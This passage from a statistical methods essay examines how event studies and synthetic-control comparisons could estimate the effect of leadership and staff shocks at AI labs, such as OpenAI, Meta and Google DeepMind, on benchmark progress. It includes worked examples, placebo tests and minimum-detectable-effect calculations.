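If a lab averages five releases a year, the expected number in 120 days is 5 × 120/365, or 1.64, so the probability of no release is e^(−1.64), or 19 per cent. A four-month gap after a shock is therefore weak evidence of a delay. The gap would have to last about 219 days before its probability fell to 5 per cent.

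A realistic rate for new best scores at OpenAI is about five a year. In Epoch AI's September data, the lab raised its own best score ten times between September 2024 and April 2026. The nine intervals between those dates averaged 65 days, which is 5.6 new bests a year. By 1 September 2026, OpenAI had gone another 131 days without a new best, longer than any of the nine intervals. Leaving out this unfinished interval would overstate the rate. The standard treatment adds the 131 days to the total time but adds no new best to the count, which lowers the rate to 4.6 a year.

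Labs plan their releases and rarely finish two major models in the same week. The nine completed intervals have a standard deviation of 27 days, whereas under the constant-rate model it would be about equal to the average of 65 days. A gamma distribution can describe waits this regular. With the same relative spread and an average of five releases a year, it gives a probability of about 7 per cent for a wait of at least 120 days, compared with 19 per cent under the constant-rate model. The 7 per cent figure is probably too low, because the spread was calculated only from completed intervals.

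Either way, the analyst must not look for a long gap first and then for a shock to explain it. Over five intervals, the chance that at least one exceeds 120 days is between 31 and 66 per cent under these two models. OpenAI went exactly 120 days without a new best between o1 in December 2024 and o3 in April 2025, and there were so many events at the lab that an analyst could easily find one to blame for the gap.

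Comparing the interval that contains a shock with the lab's average interval can also make harmless shocks look like delays, because long intervals cover more of the calendar and a random date is more likely to fall in one. If a lab's intervals alternate between 30 and 90 days, the average is 60, but a shock on a random date has a three in four chance of landing in a 90-day interval. It is fairer to compare the wait from the shock to the next release with the wait from every ordinary day in the lab's record. For OpenAI, the next new best score was more than 90 days away on 6 per cent of the days in the nine completed intervals. Including the unfinished interval raises that to at least 11 per cent.

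### The September 2024 coincidence

OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, on 12 September 2024. Thirteen days later, Mira Murati and two of the lab's research leaders announced that they were leaving. Anyone who fits a break in the frontier trend at the departures will find that progress sped up afterward.

The apparent effect is very large because the naive break attributes the whole difference between Epoch AI's slopes of 6 and 14 points a year to the departures. The reasoning line is also already 5 points above the non-reasoning line on the date of the departures. In the notation above, β₂ is 5 and β₃ is 8. After a year, the departures would seem to have added 13 points, or about two years of progress at the old rate. It is implausible that losing three leaders did this, but the regression cannot rule it out.

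A placebo test shows that the choice of date matters little. The table gives the slopes of straight lines fitted to the eighteen models in Epoch AI's data that set a frontier-wide record between March 2023 and June 2026, with the series split at four dates.

| Date of the break | Points a year before | Points a year after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2024 | 1.6 | 15.1 |
| 11 September 2024, the day before the first reasoning models | 2.3 | 14.2 |
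| 25 September 2024, the departures | 5.1 | 13.9 |
| 1 January 2025 | 8.4 | 14.6 |

The trend accelerates after all four break dates, and the acceleration is larger at two of the other three dates than at the date of the departures. Moving the break two weeks earlier more than halves the slope before it, because that slope depends heavily on whether o1-mini falls before or after the break.

Estimating the break date from the data doesn't settle the matter either. Epoch AI found a single break in the ECI, in April 2024, but its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the break in METR's time horizons in October. A LessWrong post, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, dates the change in METR's data to February or March 2024 and notes that several models without built-in reasoning are already on the faster trend. Elon Musk sued OpenAI on 29 February 2024, so an analyst who found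 that date could credit the lawsuit with the change. A forum essay, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* (title cut off), raises the possibility that the speed-up in both series partly reflects a shared flaw in how benchmarks measure ability, which would make their agreement weaker evidence that progress really sped up.

Two checks are better than moving the date. One is the order of events. OpenAI released o1-mini before the departures, so the departures can't have caused its score, although they could still have affected the slope afterwards. The other is to look at labs that the departures barely touched. DeepSeek's V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024, and R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built on V3, scored 139.7 less than a month later. That jump of 6.6 points is about as large as the one the naive regression estimates for OpenAI's departures.

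Adding a term for reasoning models to the regression would also help separate their effect from that of the departures. For OpenAI alone this barely works, because all nine of its new best scores after the departures came from reasoning models. The two changes happened at almost the same time, so no regression can separate their effects without data from outside OpenAI. The reasoning-model term would also combine several changes, since Epoch AI notes that in the same few months labs scaled up the computing used to answer questions and made heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error against a score).

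A wide margin of error would only have delayed the mistake. On the day o1-mini came out, its score of 136.6 was inside the 90 per cent prediction band around the non-reasoning line, which ran from about 127 to 138. But o1 scored 142.7 in December, more than 3 points above the top of the band. An analyst who waited for that result would have found a statistically convincing break but still attributed it to the wrong cause.

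### When insiders know first

A clean event study needs the event to be a surprise. Altman's dismissal surprised outsiders. Robison recounts that Altman had presided over OpenAI's developer conference the week before and seemed in good spirits at a dinner two days before. But OpenAI said in its statement that the dismissal followed "a deliberative review process by the board", so at least the directors had been preparing for it.

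An event study of OpenAI's models has to date a governance shock from when people who could speed up or hold back a release began to act differently, whereas a study of Microsoft's share price dates it from when the market learned of it. The date for OpenAI's models may never become public, and using the wrong one can produce a spurious effect. Suppose a lab releases a model every 73 days, and managers who expect a reorganisation bring one release forward by 30 days. The interval before that release shrinks to 43 days and the next one grows to 103. Comparing the two intervals shows a slowdown of 60 days, although the lab has moved only one release and lost no working time.

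News of an event may leak before the announcement, so financial studies leave a gap between the estimation window and the event. *The Price of Permission* leaves 30 trading days, while *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), a set of teaching notes, ends its window two days before the event. Studies can also look for movement before the announcement, as *The Effects of Twitter Sentiment on Stock Price Returns* (2015) does by including the day before each event.

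At an AI lab, the gap between the estimation window and the shock should be longer, because managers plan releases months ahead. A sensible rule is to end the window before the first reported sign of conflict and repeat the estimate with earlier dates. If the supposed effect begins before the shock, the shock is either misdated or not the cause. But finding no unusual movement before the shock doesn't show that the shock was the cause, because a lab with only two or three releases in the preceding year can have too little data to reveal any.

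### Several events in one window

In *Open Sourcing GPTs*, Habibi (2025) studied whether Meta's LLaMA model led language-model researchers to do more work, measured by their weekly code contributions on GitHub. Habibi had to deal with overlapping events, because Meta made LLaMA available to researchers on 24 February 2023 and OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. The study compared about 6,400 language-model researchers with 4,800 programmers who contributed to projects outside AI.

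Over 21 weeks, the researchers' activity dipped in the week after LLaMA's release and then climbed, with a main estimated increase of about 120 per cent. GPT-4 could have caused some of that, so Habibi repeated the analysis with daily data from 30 days before LLaMA's release to 17 days after it, just before GPT-4 appeared. The increase was smaller but still statistically significant. Across all the methods and windows, it ranged from 40 to 140 per cent. Habibi thinks the short window gave a smaller figure because the effect was still building. That is plausible, but the figure would also be smaller if GPT-4 had caused part of the later rise. A daily plot shows no jump at GPT-4's release, which is some evidence against the GPT-4 explanation.

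Shortening the window worked because Habibi had thousands of people to observe each day. A lab with five releases a year has about a one in five chance of releasing anything in a 17-day window. For most governance shocks, a window short enough to exclude other events will also be too short to capture the outcome.

The regression can instead include a separate change in level and slope for each event, as *The performance of interrupted time series designs* describes. But estimating these changes requires several observations between the events, and OpenAI released no scored model between 12 and 25 September 2024.

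Pooling many shocks is more promising. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, combined several American policy announcements, most importantly export controls on chips. They counted how often developers copied language-model projects on GitHub to work on them. Around these events, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. Averaging over several events reduces the influence of a coincidence around any one of them, and comparing Chinese projects with American ones helps remove changes common to both countries. They still describe the result as an association. A pooled study of AI labs would need similar caution because it would average different kinds of shock, such as the dismissal of a chief executive and the closure of a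 safety team, and would assume that other events near each shock were unrelated to it.

### Shocks that follow bad results

Sometimes the lab's performance causes the shock. A company that has just released a disappointing model is more likely to replace the people in charge. The next model will then probably look better even if the new managers achieve nothing, because unusually bad results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones (regression to the mean).

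The illusion of recovery is larger when less of a bad result persists. Let d be one release's distance from the lab's trend, and let r be the correlation between such distances in successive releases. If the relationship is linear, the expected distance of the next release is r × d. If r is 0.5, a lab that lands 4 points below its trend should expect to be 2 points below it next time, and a new chief who had no effect would appear to have recovered 2 points. If the low score was entirely bad luck or measurement error, r is 0 and the apparent recovery is the full 4 points.

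For example, the score of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 1.6 points in May 2025 and rose by 2.8 in June. If Google had replaced the head of the project in mid-May, the new head could have claimed credit for the whole rise. The uncertainty intervals for the May and June scores overlap, so some of the dip and recovery may have been noise.

The bias can also run the other way. Researchers often stay until a big project is released, so a departure may follow an unusually good model. The next release is likely to look disappointing by comparison, and observers will blame the loss of talent. Murati's exit soon after o1-preview fits at least the first half of this pattern.

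Part of the remedy is to fit the lab's trend to several releases and leave out the one that prompted the shock. This keeps a single bad score from lowering the prediction, but it doesn't show how much the lab would have recovered anyway. To estimate that, the analyst needs other releases that fell equally far below trend and did not lead to a change of management. If the labs behind those releases recovered just as much, the new managers at the shocked lab deserve no credit for its recovery. One lab's history will rarely contain enough such cases, so most have to come from its rivals.

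## Comparing a lab with its rivals: synthetic control

A lab's rivals buy the same generations of chips and read the same papers, so their progress after a shock is evidence of how the shocked lab would have done without it. Synthetic control is based on the idea that an average of several rivals might stand in for the lab, even though no single rival is similar enough. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010), in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, set out the method's standard form in a study of a tobacco-control programme that California adopted in 1988. They compared California with a weighted average of other American states and estimated that, by 2000, Californians were buying about 26 fewer packs of cigarettes per person a year than they would have without the programme.

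### Building a counterfactual lab

The unaffected labs that an analyst could use for the comparison form the donor pool. Call the shocked lab number 1 and the J donors numbers 2 to J + 1, and let Yⱼₜ be lab j's best score at time t. The synthetic control is a weighted average of the donors:

synthetic score at time t = Σ wⱼYⱼₜ.

Each weight wⱼ is zero or more, and the weights sum to one. The analyst chooses the weights that make the gap between the lab and its synthetic control before the shock as small as possible, usually by minimising the sum of the squared gaps. The weights then stay fixed, and the estimated effect at any later date is the gap on that date:

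effect at time t = Y₁ₜ − Σ wⱼYⱼₜ.

The match can include other traits that predict progress, such as staff numbers or computing power. *Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie, 2021) gives the example of German reunification in 1990. The best match for West Germany was 42 per cent Austria, 22 per cent the United States, 16 per cent Japan, 11 per cent Switzerland and 9 per cent the Netherlands. In the decade before reunification, this mix had an average income per head of $15,802, against $15,809 for West Germany. A plain average of the sixteen donor countries was $13,669.

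A match before the event is useful only if it would have lasted. The usual argument that it would starts from a model of what each lab would have scored without the shock:

Yⱼₜ = δₜ + λₜμⱼ + εⱼₜ.

Here δₜ is a trend that all labs share, μⱼ is a hidden trait of lab j, λₜ is how much that trait is worth at time t, and εⱼₜ is noise. The trait might be a lab's skill at reinforcement learning, which became far more valuable once reasoning models arrived. If a mix of rivals tracks a lab closely for years while λₜ varies, the mix almost certainly has about the same μ as the lab. If it tracks the lab for only a few months, noise may have hidden a difference in μ, and the two will diverge later even without a shock. The possible bias therefore shrinks as the period before the shock gets longer, and grows with the noise and the number of donors. The California study had 19 years of data before the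 programme, whereas Meta set only five best scores between February 2023 and April 2025.

The rule that weights can't be negative prevents extrapolation, because a mix can never score higher than its best donor or lower than its worst. Ordinary regression allows negative weights, and in the German example it gave Greece a weight of minus 9 per cent, which is hard to interpret. The weights in synthetic control also depend only on data from before the shock. An analyst could publish them in the week a chief executive is dismissed, before the lab or its rivals release anything new, and would then be unable to pick the comparison that gives the most interesting answer.

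### The placebo test and its floor

Synthetic control produces a gap but no standard error. To judge whether the gap is unusual, the analyst pretends that each donor had the shock, builds a synthetic control for it from the other labs, and records the gap that follows. Some labs fit badly even before the shock, so the usual statistic is a ratio:

rⱼ = typical gap after the shock ÷ typical gap before it,

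where "typical" means the square root of the average squared gap. The p-value is the share of all J + 1 labs, including the shocked one, whose ratio is at least as large as the shocked lab's. Since the shocked lab always counts itself, the p-value can't be smaller than 1/(J + 1). With seven donors the floor is 0.125. Reaching the conventional threshold of 0.05 takes at least 19 donors, which is more than the number of labs with a long record of competitive models.

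Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, hit this floor even with much better data than any study of labs could have. They used monthly counts for twenty subject archives since 2018 to test whether the number of mathematics papers on the preprint server arXiv was unusually high in 2026. They fitted a mix of eighteen other archives through December 2025, and it stayed within 2 per cent of the mathematics total in each of the last four years of that period. From January to August 2026, mathematics had 47,127 entries against 42,113 for the mix, a gap of 11.9 per cent. When they left out one donor archive at a time, the gap stayed between 11.3 and 13.4 per cent.

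For the placebo test, Nee and colleagues removed four archives with very poor fits, which left fifteen. Mathematics had the largest ratio of the fifteen, so its p-value was 1/15, or 0.067, the lowest possible with that many archives. They also ran a placebo test in time, pretending that the event had happened in 2025. This gave a gap of −6.6 per cent, more than half the size of the real estimate, which is another reason for caution.

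Lei and Sudijono (2024), in *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests*, prove that the ordinary placebo test has no power when the significance threshold is below 1/N, where N is the number of units including the treated one. With eight labs, 1/N is 0.125, so the test cannot detect an effect of any size at a threshold of 0.05. Their alternative leaves out two units at a time, which raises the number of comparisons from about N to about N². On the California data, with 39 states, it gives a p-value of 0.024 instead of 0.026. It can also produce p-values below 1/N in small samples, but its guarantee against false alarms is then weaker than the threshold suggests. With eight labs and a threshold of 0.05, the proven limit on the false-alarm rate is one in eight. The rate was usually lower in their simulations, but those used 30 states.

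A placebo p-value also rests on the assumption that every lab was equally likely to have had the shock, which is hard to defend because companies tend to reorganise labs that have just disappointed them. Abadie also advises leaving out donors that went through a similar event, or a large shock of their own, during the study. Google and OpenAI both had governance shocks in 2023, and Meta reorganised its AI work in 2025. An analyst who applied this advice strictly to any two-year window would have few donors left, and removing each one raises the smallest p-value the test can produce.

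### OpenAI in 2023: no rival scored high enough

Just before Altman's dismissal, OpenAI's best score in Epoch AI's September 2026 data was GPT-4's 126.2. Anthropic was the closest rival, with Claude Instant at 121.1, followed by the Chinese start-up 01.AI at 117.0, Google at 114.7 and Meta at 113.6. A weighted average of the rivals can't exceed the highest rival's score, so no set of weights reaches 126.2. The closest synthetic OpenAI gives Anthropic all the weight and falls 5.1 points short, which was about ten months of progress at the pace of non-reasoning models.

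Abadie and colleagues recommend against using the method when the fit is this poor. If someone used it anyway, the 5.1-point gap would disappear on 29 February 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus at 126.5. This would be weak evidence that the board crisis set OpenAI back, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight months before the crisis, and a follower is likely to catch up with a fixed score eventually, whatever happens at the leading lab.

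Accounting for the uncertainty intervals doesn't make the comparison reliable. GPT-4's interval (120.8 to 130.1) overlaps Claude Instant's (114.5 to 123.8), so the true gap may have been smaller than 5.1 points. But if the two labs match only when we assume errors of the right size and direction, we shouldn't expect the match to last.

The same problem affects any lab at the frontier, because no donor scores higher. OpenAI has held the record most of the time since March 2023, so its governance shocks, which have drawn the most attention, are also the hardest to study with this method.

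### Meta in 2025: a match that depends on Mistral

Meta was well behind the frontier in the spring of 2025, before it reorganised, so it had rivals on both sides and an exact match is possible. Take 1 May 2025 as the matching date and use two donors, the Chinese company Alibaba and the French company Mistral. In Epoch AI's data, the three best scores on that day were 133.03 for Meta, 139.64 for Alibaba and 128.77 for Mistral. If w is Alibaba's weight, then

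139.64w + 128.77(1 − w) = 133.03,

w = (133.03 − 128.77) / (139.64 − 128.77) = 4.26 / 10.87 = 0.392.

The synthetic Meta is therefore about 39 per cent Alibaba and 61 per cent Mistral. Meta's next scored model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026 with a score of 152.56. By then Alibaba had reached 149.37 and Mistral 135.33, so the mix stood at

0.392 × 149.37 + 0.608 × 135.33 = 140.83.

The estimated effect is 152.56 − 140.83, or 11.7 points. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, the reorganisation would seem to have gained Meta about ten months.

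This estimate depends heavily on the date of the analysis. On 7 April 2026, Meta's best score was still 133.03, so the estimated effect was −7.8, a large loss. The estimate had become a very large gain by 28 April, when Mistral released a model that scored 142.51. That release had nothing to do with Meta, but it lifted the mix to 145.2 and cut the estimated effect by more than a third, to 7.4.

The matching date matters as much. On 10 April 2025, before Alibaba released Qwen3, a mix of 92 per cent Alibaba and 8 per cent Mistral matched Meta exactly, and the effect a year later would have been only 4.3 points. After 7 May 2025, no mix of the two could match Meta exactly, because Mistral had released a model that scored 135.33 and both donors were above Meta.

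An exact match on one day can also easily happen by luck, so the weights should be tested on earlier dates. On 1 August 2024, the 39/61 mix scored 126.7 against Meta's 129.0, an error of 2.3 points. On 1 May 2024, the error was 4.7 points. A more standard approach is to choose the weights that fit best over several dates. For these two donors and six quarterly dates from February 2024 to May 2025, the best weights are 24 per cent Alibaba and 76 per cent Mistral, which give a typical error of 2.2 points and raise the estimated effect on 8 April 2026 to 13.9.

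The choice of Alibaba matters little. The table shows the same calculation with each of six leading labs as Mistral's partner. Each combination matches Meta exactly on 1 May 2025.

| Mistral's partner | Partner's weight | Mix on 8 April 2026 | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 23% | 140.7 | 11.8 |
| Google DeepMind | 27% | 140.5 | 12.1 |
| Anthropic | 33% | 141.8 | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek | 39% | 139.7 | 12.9 |
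| Alibaba | 39% | 140.8 | 11.7 |
| xAI | 41% | 142.3 | 10.3 |

The estimates agree because Mistral makes up most of every mix, and Mistral's best score rose by only 6.6 points in those eleven months. Every other lab in the table was at least 6 points above Meta on 1 May 2025, so without Mistral the closest synthetic Meta is 100 per cent xAI. xAI was 6.0 points ahead of Meta before the reorganisation and 0.5 behind on the day Muse Spark came out. The estimated effect falls from about 12 points to 0.5, but the fit is too poor to trust the new estimate.

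Microsoft could replace Mistral, since its Phi-4 model scored 131.0, but Epoch AI's data contain no score for a later Microsoft model. Microsoft would make up about three-quarters of the synthetic Meta, and the effect would grow to 17 points only because Microsoft has no later score to update its first.

The calculation therefore mostly measures how much faster Meta improved than Mistral. Mistral has a fraction of Meta's money and computing power, so its slow year is a poor guide to what Meta would have done under its old management. Abadie warns about matches like this, where the average looks right but the donors themselves are very different from the treated unit.

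### When staff move to the comparison labs

Even a perfect match before the shock would mislead if the shock then changed the donors. Such interference is most likely when people who leave one lab join or found another. Let τ be the true effect on the shocked lab and sⱼ the effect of the same shock on donor j. If the match would otherwise have held, the measured gap is

measured effect = τ − Σ wⱼsⱼ.

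Suppose a lab loses researchers and its score ends up 3 points lower than it would have been. A rival that hired them, and gained 2 points as a result, makes up half the weight of the lab's synthetic control. The measured effect is −3 − 0.5 × 2, or −4, so the comparison overstates the loss by a third.

If departures only ever help rivals, this bias can only exaggerate the loss, so a study that found no loss would be fairly good evidence that there wasn't one. But a shock could also hurt rivals, for example by frightening investors away from the whole industry or by removing a competitor they were racing against. The measured loss would then be too small. Abadie similarly points out that if German reunification also harmed Austria, the comparison understates the harm to West Germany. If a reorganised lab recruits from its donor labs, the comparison exaggerates its recovery, because losing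 staff lowers the donors' scores.

Anthropic is the extreme case of interference, because it would not have existed without the departures from OpenAI. It later became OpenAI's closest rival, but a study of how much its founders' exit set OpenAI back could not use it as a donor, because it has no record from before the exit to match on. The exit also affects a study of the 2023 board crisis, since OpenAI's nearest donor was itself the product of an earlier shock to OpenAI.

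Thinking Machines, Murati's company, has had much less effect on such comparisons so far. Its first scored models came out in July 2026, almost 22 months after she announced her exit, so until then a study of OpenAI could ignore it as a donor. The better of those models scored 150.2, about nine months behind the frontier and more than 11 points below OpenAI's best. The departures may still have been a loss to OpenAI, and a comparison with other labs would have measured that loss without much distortion from Thinking Machines.

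The 2026 departures from Google DeepMind are harder to handle because most of those who left joined established rivals. Zeki Data figures reported by Nolan show that three in five of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 joined Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, which an analyst would naturally use as donors. Anthropic held the frontier from June 2026 until at least the end of August, with Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, while DeepMind's best model was more than 5 points behind. If the new arrivals helped Anthropic at all, the moves could have raised the frontier while lowering DeepMind's trajectory. Zeki's figures count people but don't measure their importance, so they can't establish how large either effect was.

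Comparing labs can't show what happened to the frontier, even with more donors. Wei (2026) shows why in *Learning about Treatment Effects in Panels under Unknown Interference*. Adding the same amount to τ and to every sⱼ leaves the measured gap unchanged, because the weights sum to one. If the measured effect is −3, the lab may have lost 3 points while its rivals were unaffected, or lost 1 point while every rival gained 2. The frontier would rise in the second case if a rival led it, and would not rise in the first, yet every synthetic control gives the same estimate in both.

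The arXiv study illustrates such a shared change. Mathematics submissions in 2026 were 36.8 per cent above their own pre-2022 trend but only 11.9 per cent above the mix of other archives, because submissions had sped up in most fields. If generative AI caused much of the speed-up everywhere, the comparison removes the part of its effect that all archives share. Nee and colleagues therefore present their estimate as an excess specific to mathematics, not as the total effect of AI.

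### Removing the affected donors

One way to handle interference is to exclude any lab that hired from the shocked one, but this tends to remove the best comparisons, because the labs that hire a company's researchers are usually those doing the most similar work. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which a broad definition of who was affected discards good controls and a narrow one leaves contaminated controls in the pool.

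Excluding Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI would make DeepMind much harder to match. The only remaining lab that scored above DeepMind's 157.1 in Epoch AI's September data was Moonshot, a Chinese company, at 157.3. A match would be barely possible, and it would depend on Moonshot much as Meta's depended on Mistral. US limits on chip exports also affect Chinese labs in ways that don't apply to DeepMind.

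Statistical screening could in principle find the affected donors. *Spillover Detection for Donor Selection in Synthetic Control Models* (2024) predicts each donor's later values from data before the event and rejects donors that depart from the prediction. *Short-Run Multi-Outcome Effects of Nightlife Regulation in San Juan* (2025), which had only six usable donors, ran the analysis on a series of false dates before the event. It rejected any municipality that was unstable for at least four quarters in a row, because one bad donor has more influence in a small pool. Both approaches need donors whose outcomes normally change smoothly. A screen can't easily distinguish a jump like the one DeepSeek made with its first reasoning model from a jump caused by the arrival of a rival's best researchers.

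### Matching changes instead of levels

A lab that scores too high or too low to match might still have improved at the same rate as its rivals. The analyst can therefore compare gains, or subtract each lab's average before the shock and match what remains. Either method allows a comparison for OpenAI in 2023, but assumes that its 5.1-point lead over Anthropic would have lasted. The sign of the estimated effect against Anthropic depends on which lab released a model most recently. The estimate is −5.4 points at the end of February 2024 and +1.5 points in mid-September, after OpenAI released o1-mini.

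From 1 May 2025 to 8 April 2026, Meta gained 19.5 points, while seven rivals (the six in the table and Mistral) gained 10.1 on average, with a range from 6.6 to 13.2. The estimated effect is 9.4 points. Meta ranks first of eight, which gives a p-value of 0.125, the lowest possible with eight labs. If the comparison had ended a day earlier, when Meta had gained nothing, the estimated effect would have been −10.1 points. Meta would have ranked last, and a test for a slowdown would have given the same p-value.

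A placebo test in time also weakens the case for an effect. Between 1 May 2024 and 8 April 2025, before the reorganisation, Meta gained 10.5 points. The five rivals with general-purpose models in the data at the start (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and Mistral) gained 17.3 on average. The method therefore shows a shortfall of almost 7 points that the reorganisation could not have caused. An error of that size makes it hard to rely much on an estimated effect of 9.4 points.

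A lab that is far behind may also improve faster than the leaders, because it can copy published methods and hire people who already know what works. Economists have the same concern about comparing poor and rich countries, and Abadie notes that in such cases a credible comparison has to match the level as well as the trend. Taking differences also adds noise. If the errors in two scores are independent and each has standard deviation σ, the error in their difference has standard deviation σ√2.

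*The Harmonic Synthetic Control Method* (2026) explains why neither matching on levels nor matching on changes is always better. Matching on levels can pair units that only happened to drift together, if each mostly follows its own drifting path. Matching on changes removes any trend the units share, and that trend is what makes a donor useful. AI labs probably have both kinds of movement, and five or six best scores per lab are too few to tell how much of each.

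### Synthetic difference-in-differences and generalised synthetic control

Synthetic difference-in-differences, which Arkhangelsky and colleagues introduced in 2021, weights the donors so that their trend runs parallel to the treated lab's, even if their scores are at a different level. It also gives more weight to the earlier dates that best predict the donors' later scores. The estimate is the lab's change from those dates to the period after the shock, minus the weighted donors' change. This avoids the failure for OpenAI in 2023 and is less arbitrary than relying on a single starting date such as 1 May 2025. However, it assumes that the lab and its weighted donors would have continued in parallel without the shock. The arrival of reasoning models makes that doubtful, because no earlier period resembles the one that followed. With only one shocked lab, the standard error has to come from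 placebo runs on the donors, so a small pool remains a problem.

Generalised synthetic control estimates λₜ and μⱼ explicitly. As *Synthetic Control Misconceptions* (2026) describes it, the analyst uses only the control units to estimate what changed over time (λₜ), then uses the treated unit's earlier record to estimate how it responds to those changes (μⱼ). Combining the two gives the counterfactual. *A Practical Guide to Counterfactual Estimators for Causal Inference* (Liu, Wang and Xu, 2021) treats this as one of several methods that fill in the missing outcomes directly. The method can handle a lab that scores above all its donors, but only by extrapolating, which the original synthetic control method was designed to prevent.

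The larger obstacle is that synthetic control needs a lot of data. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, applied it to 171,394 papers from 57 computer-science conferences, using conferences outside AI to estimate what would have happened at AI conferences without the sudden rise of deep learning in 2012. They estimated that large technology firms published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than they otherwise would have. Even with that much data, interference may have inflated the estimate, since researchers who switched to AI would have published less at the comparison conferences. Meta has only five best scores from before its reorganisation. A model with a starting level and two hidden traits would need three of them to estimate Meta's own parameters, leaving two to check the model.

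### Estimators that allow spillovers

Other methods keep the affected donors and estimate the spillovers along with the main effect. *The inclusive Synthetic Control Method* (2024) builds a synthetic control for the treated unit and another for each affected donor, allowing each to contain the other. Suppose lab A has the shock and lab B hires its staff. B makes up 50 per cent of synthetic A, and A makes up 40 per cent of synthetic B. If the measured gaps are −4 for A and +3.2 for B, then

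τ − 0.5s = −4 and s − 0.4τ = 3.2.

Solving these two equations gives a true effect of −3 on A and +2 on B. The calculation is simple, but the analyst must know which labs the shock affected and have some unaffected labs to use for comparison. The unaffected labs make up half of synthetic A and 60 per cent of synthetic B, so they also have to fit well. When researchers from one lab move to labs across most of the industry, there may be no unaffected lab that fits well.

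Cao and Dowd (2019), in *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects*, estimate both kinds of effect when the analyst can specify the pattern of spillovers in advance. They found evidence of spillovers to other states from California's tobacco programme, the method's best-known application. For labs, the analyst might assume that each rival's gain is proportional to the number of people it hired from the affected lab. That would be a strong assumption, because one chief scientist can matter more than fifty recent graduates. The estimator's guarantees also rely on long records, which labs don't have.

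Wei's approach requires less knowledge. The analyst sets limits on how large the spillovers could be and how badly each possible mix of donors could fit, then finds every effect consistent with those limits. Wei applied it to an Arizona law requiring employers to check whether new hires could work legally, which may have sent migrants to the states used for comparison. An earlier synthetic control study found that the law reduced the target group's share of the population by 1.5 percentage points. After allowing for unknown spillovers, Wei could not rule out either that figure or zero, or tell whether the effect was positive or negative.

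Total spillovers are harder to bound for an AI lab than they were for Arizona. A migrant who leaves Arizona can live in only one other state at a time, so Wei could base the bound on the size of the target population. But a researcher who changes labs may teach a method to hundreds of new colleagues while the old lab continues to use it. An analyst studying labs would therefore have to choose the bound largely by judgment, and the range of possible effects would depend heavily on that choice.

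## How large an effect would have to be to show

Comparing a lab with its past or its rivals will produce an estimate of any shock's effect, but often one too close to zero to count as an effect. We learn little from such a result unless the study would have detected a real effect. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a given dataset and test would usually detect. For a single shock at a leading lab, it is at least about six months of progress.

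### From an interval to a detectable effect

At the conventional 5 per cent threshold, a test reports an effect when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. "Usually" conventionally means four times in five. For a normally distributed estimate to pass the threshold that often, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it:

minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error.

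The standard error of a score is about the width of its 90 per cent interval, which Epoch AI publishes, divided by 3.29. GPT-4's interval is 9.3 points wide, which is more than 18 months of progress at 6 points a year. By mid-2026, a frontier model's interval was about 6 points wide, or about 5 months of progress at 14 points a year.

These intervals cover only the error in measuring one score, but an analyst also has to predict what the lab would have scored without the shock. Epoch AI's prediction interval for the next frontier model comes closer to covering both sources of error. Epoch refits the trend to 500 resampled versions of its data and adds the scatter of models around the line. On 9 June 2026 the interval ran from 158.9 to 166.9, a width of 8 points, or 7 months. The scatter already includes measurement error, so adding the interval for the model's own score would count that error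 twice.

| Source of uncertainty | Width of 90% interval, points | Minimum detectable effect, points | In months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's score alone, March 2023 | 9.3 | 7.9 | 16 |
| A frontier model's score alone, mid-2026 | 6 | 5.1 | 4 |
| Next frontier model, November 2023 | 12.2 | 10.4 | 21 |
| Next frontier model, June 2026 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 6 |

Suppose a shock in mid-2026 delayed a lab by two months, or 2.3 points. A test against the trend would have detected it about 16 per cent of the time. To count as detected, the estimated loss would have had to be at least 4.8 points, twice the true size. If the estimate had been zero, the 95 per cent confidence interval would still have included a delay of four months.

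Even these figures are optimistic. The November 2023 row uses a trend that Epoch AI fitted to models released up to February 2025, but an analyst at the time would have had only one data point for it, GPT-4. Predictions also get less precise further ahead. Epoch's interval for 1 January 2027, less than seven months after the last model used to fit it, is 10.1 points wide, which raises the minimum detectable effect to 8.6 points. The trend also includes only models that set a record. A lab in trouble may release a model that doesn't, and that model's distance from the frontier could be much harder to predict.

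The conversion to months also depends on the slope. At the 8 points a year that Epoch AI earlier estimated for the period before April 2024, the 21 months in the table would be 16. The forum essay *General capability* raises a deeper problem, that modelling assumptions determine the size of an ECI point. It compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 is not really the same improvement as going from 115 to 130. If so, losing 5 points in 2023 may be quite different from losing 5 points in 2026, and it's safer to compare each loss with the pace of progress at the time.

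Release dates may be more sensitive than scores. OpenAI's nine completed intervals between new best scores have a standard deviation of 27 days. Predicting one more interval therefore has a standard error of about 28 days, which makes the minimum detectable delay about 80 days. Counting the unfinished interval of 131 days as if it had ended on 1 September 2026 raises this to 97 days. A three-month delay that would be undetectable in the scores might therefore be detectable in the dates, although the lab can hide it by releasing a weaker model on time.

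### Pauses with a known dose

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic deliberately stopped or postponed some of their training. The labs stated how long these pauses lasted, so the pauses help test the methods, even though they aren't governance shocks because the same people stayed in charge. If a study can't detect a pause of known length, it has little chance of detecting a dismissal that made the lab lose a similar amount of work.

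The simplest calculation assumes that each lost day of training delays progress by one day. The last column of the table uses the standard error for June 2026. If there were no effect, a test at the 5 per cent threshold would still give a positive result 5 per cent of the time.

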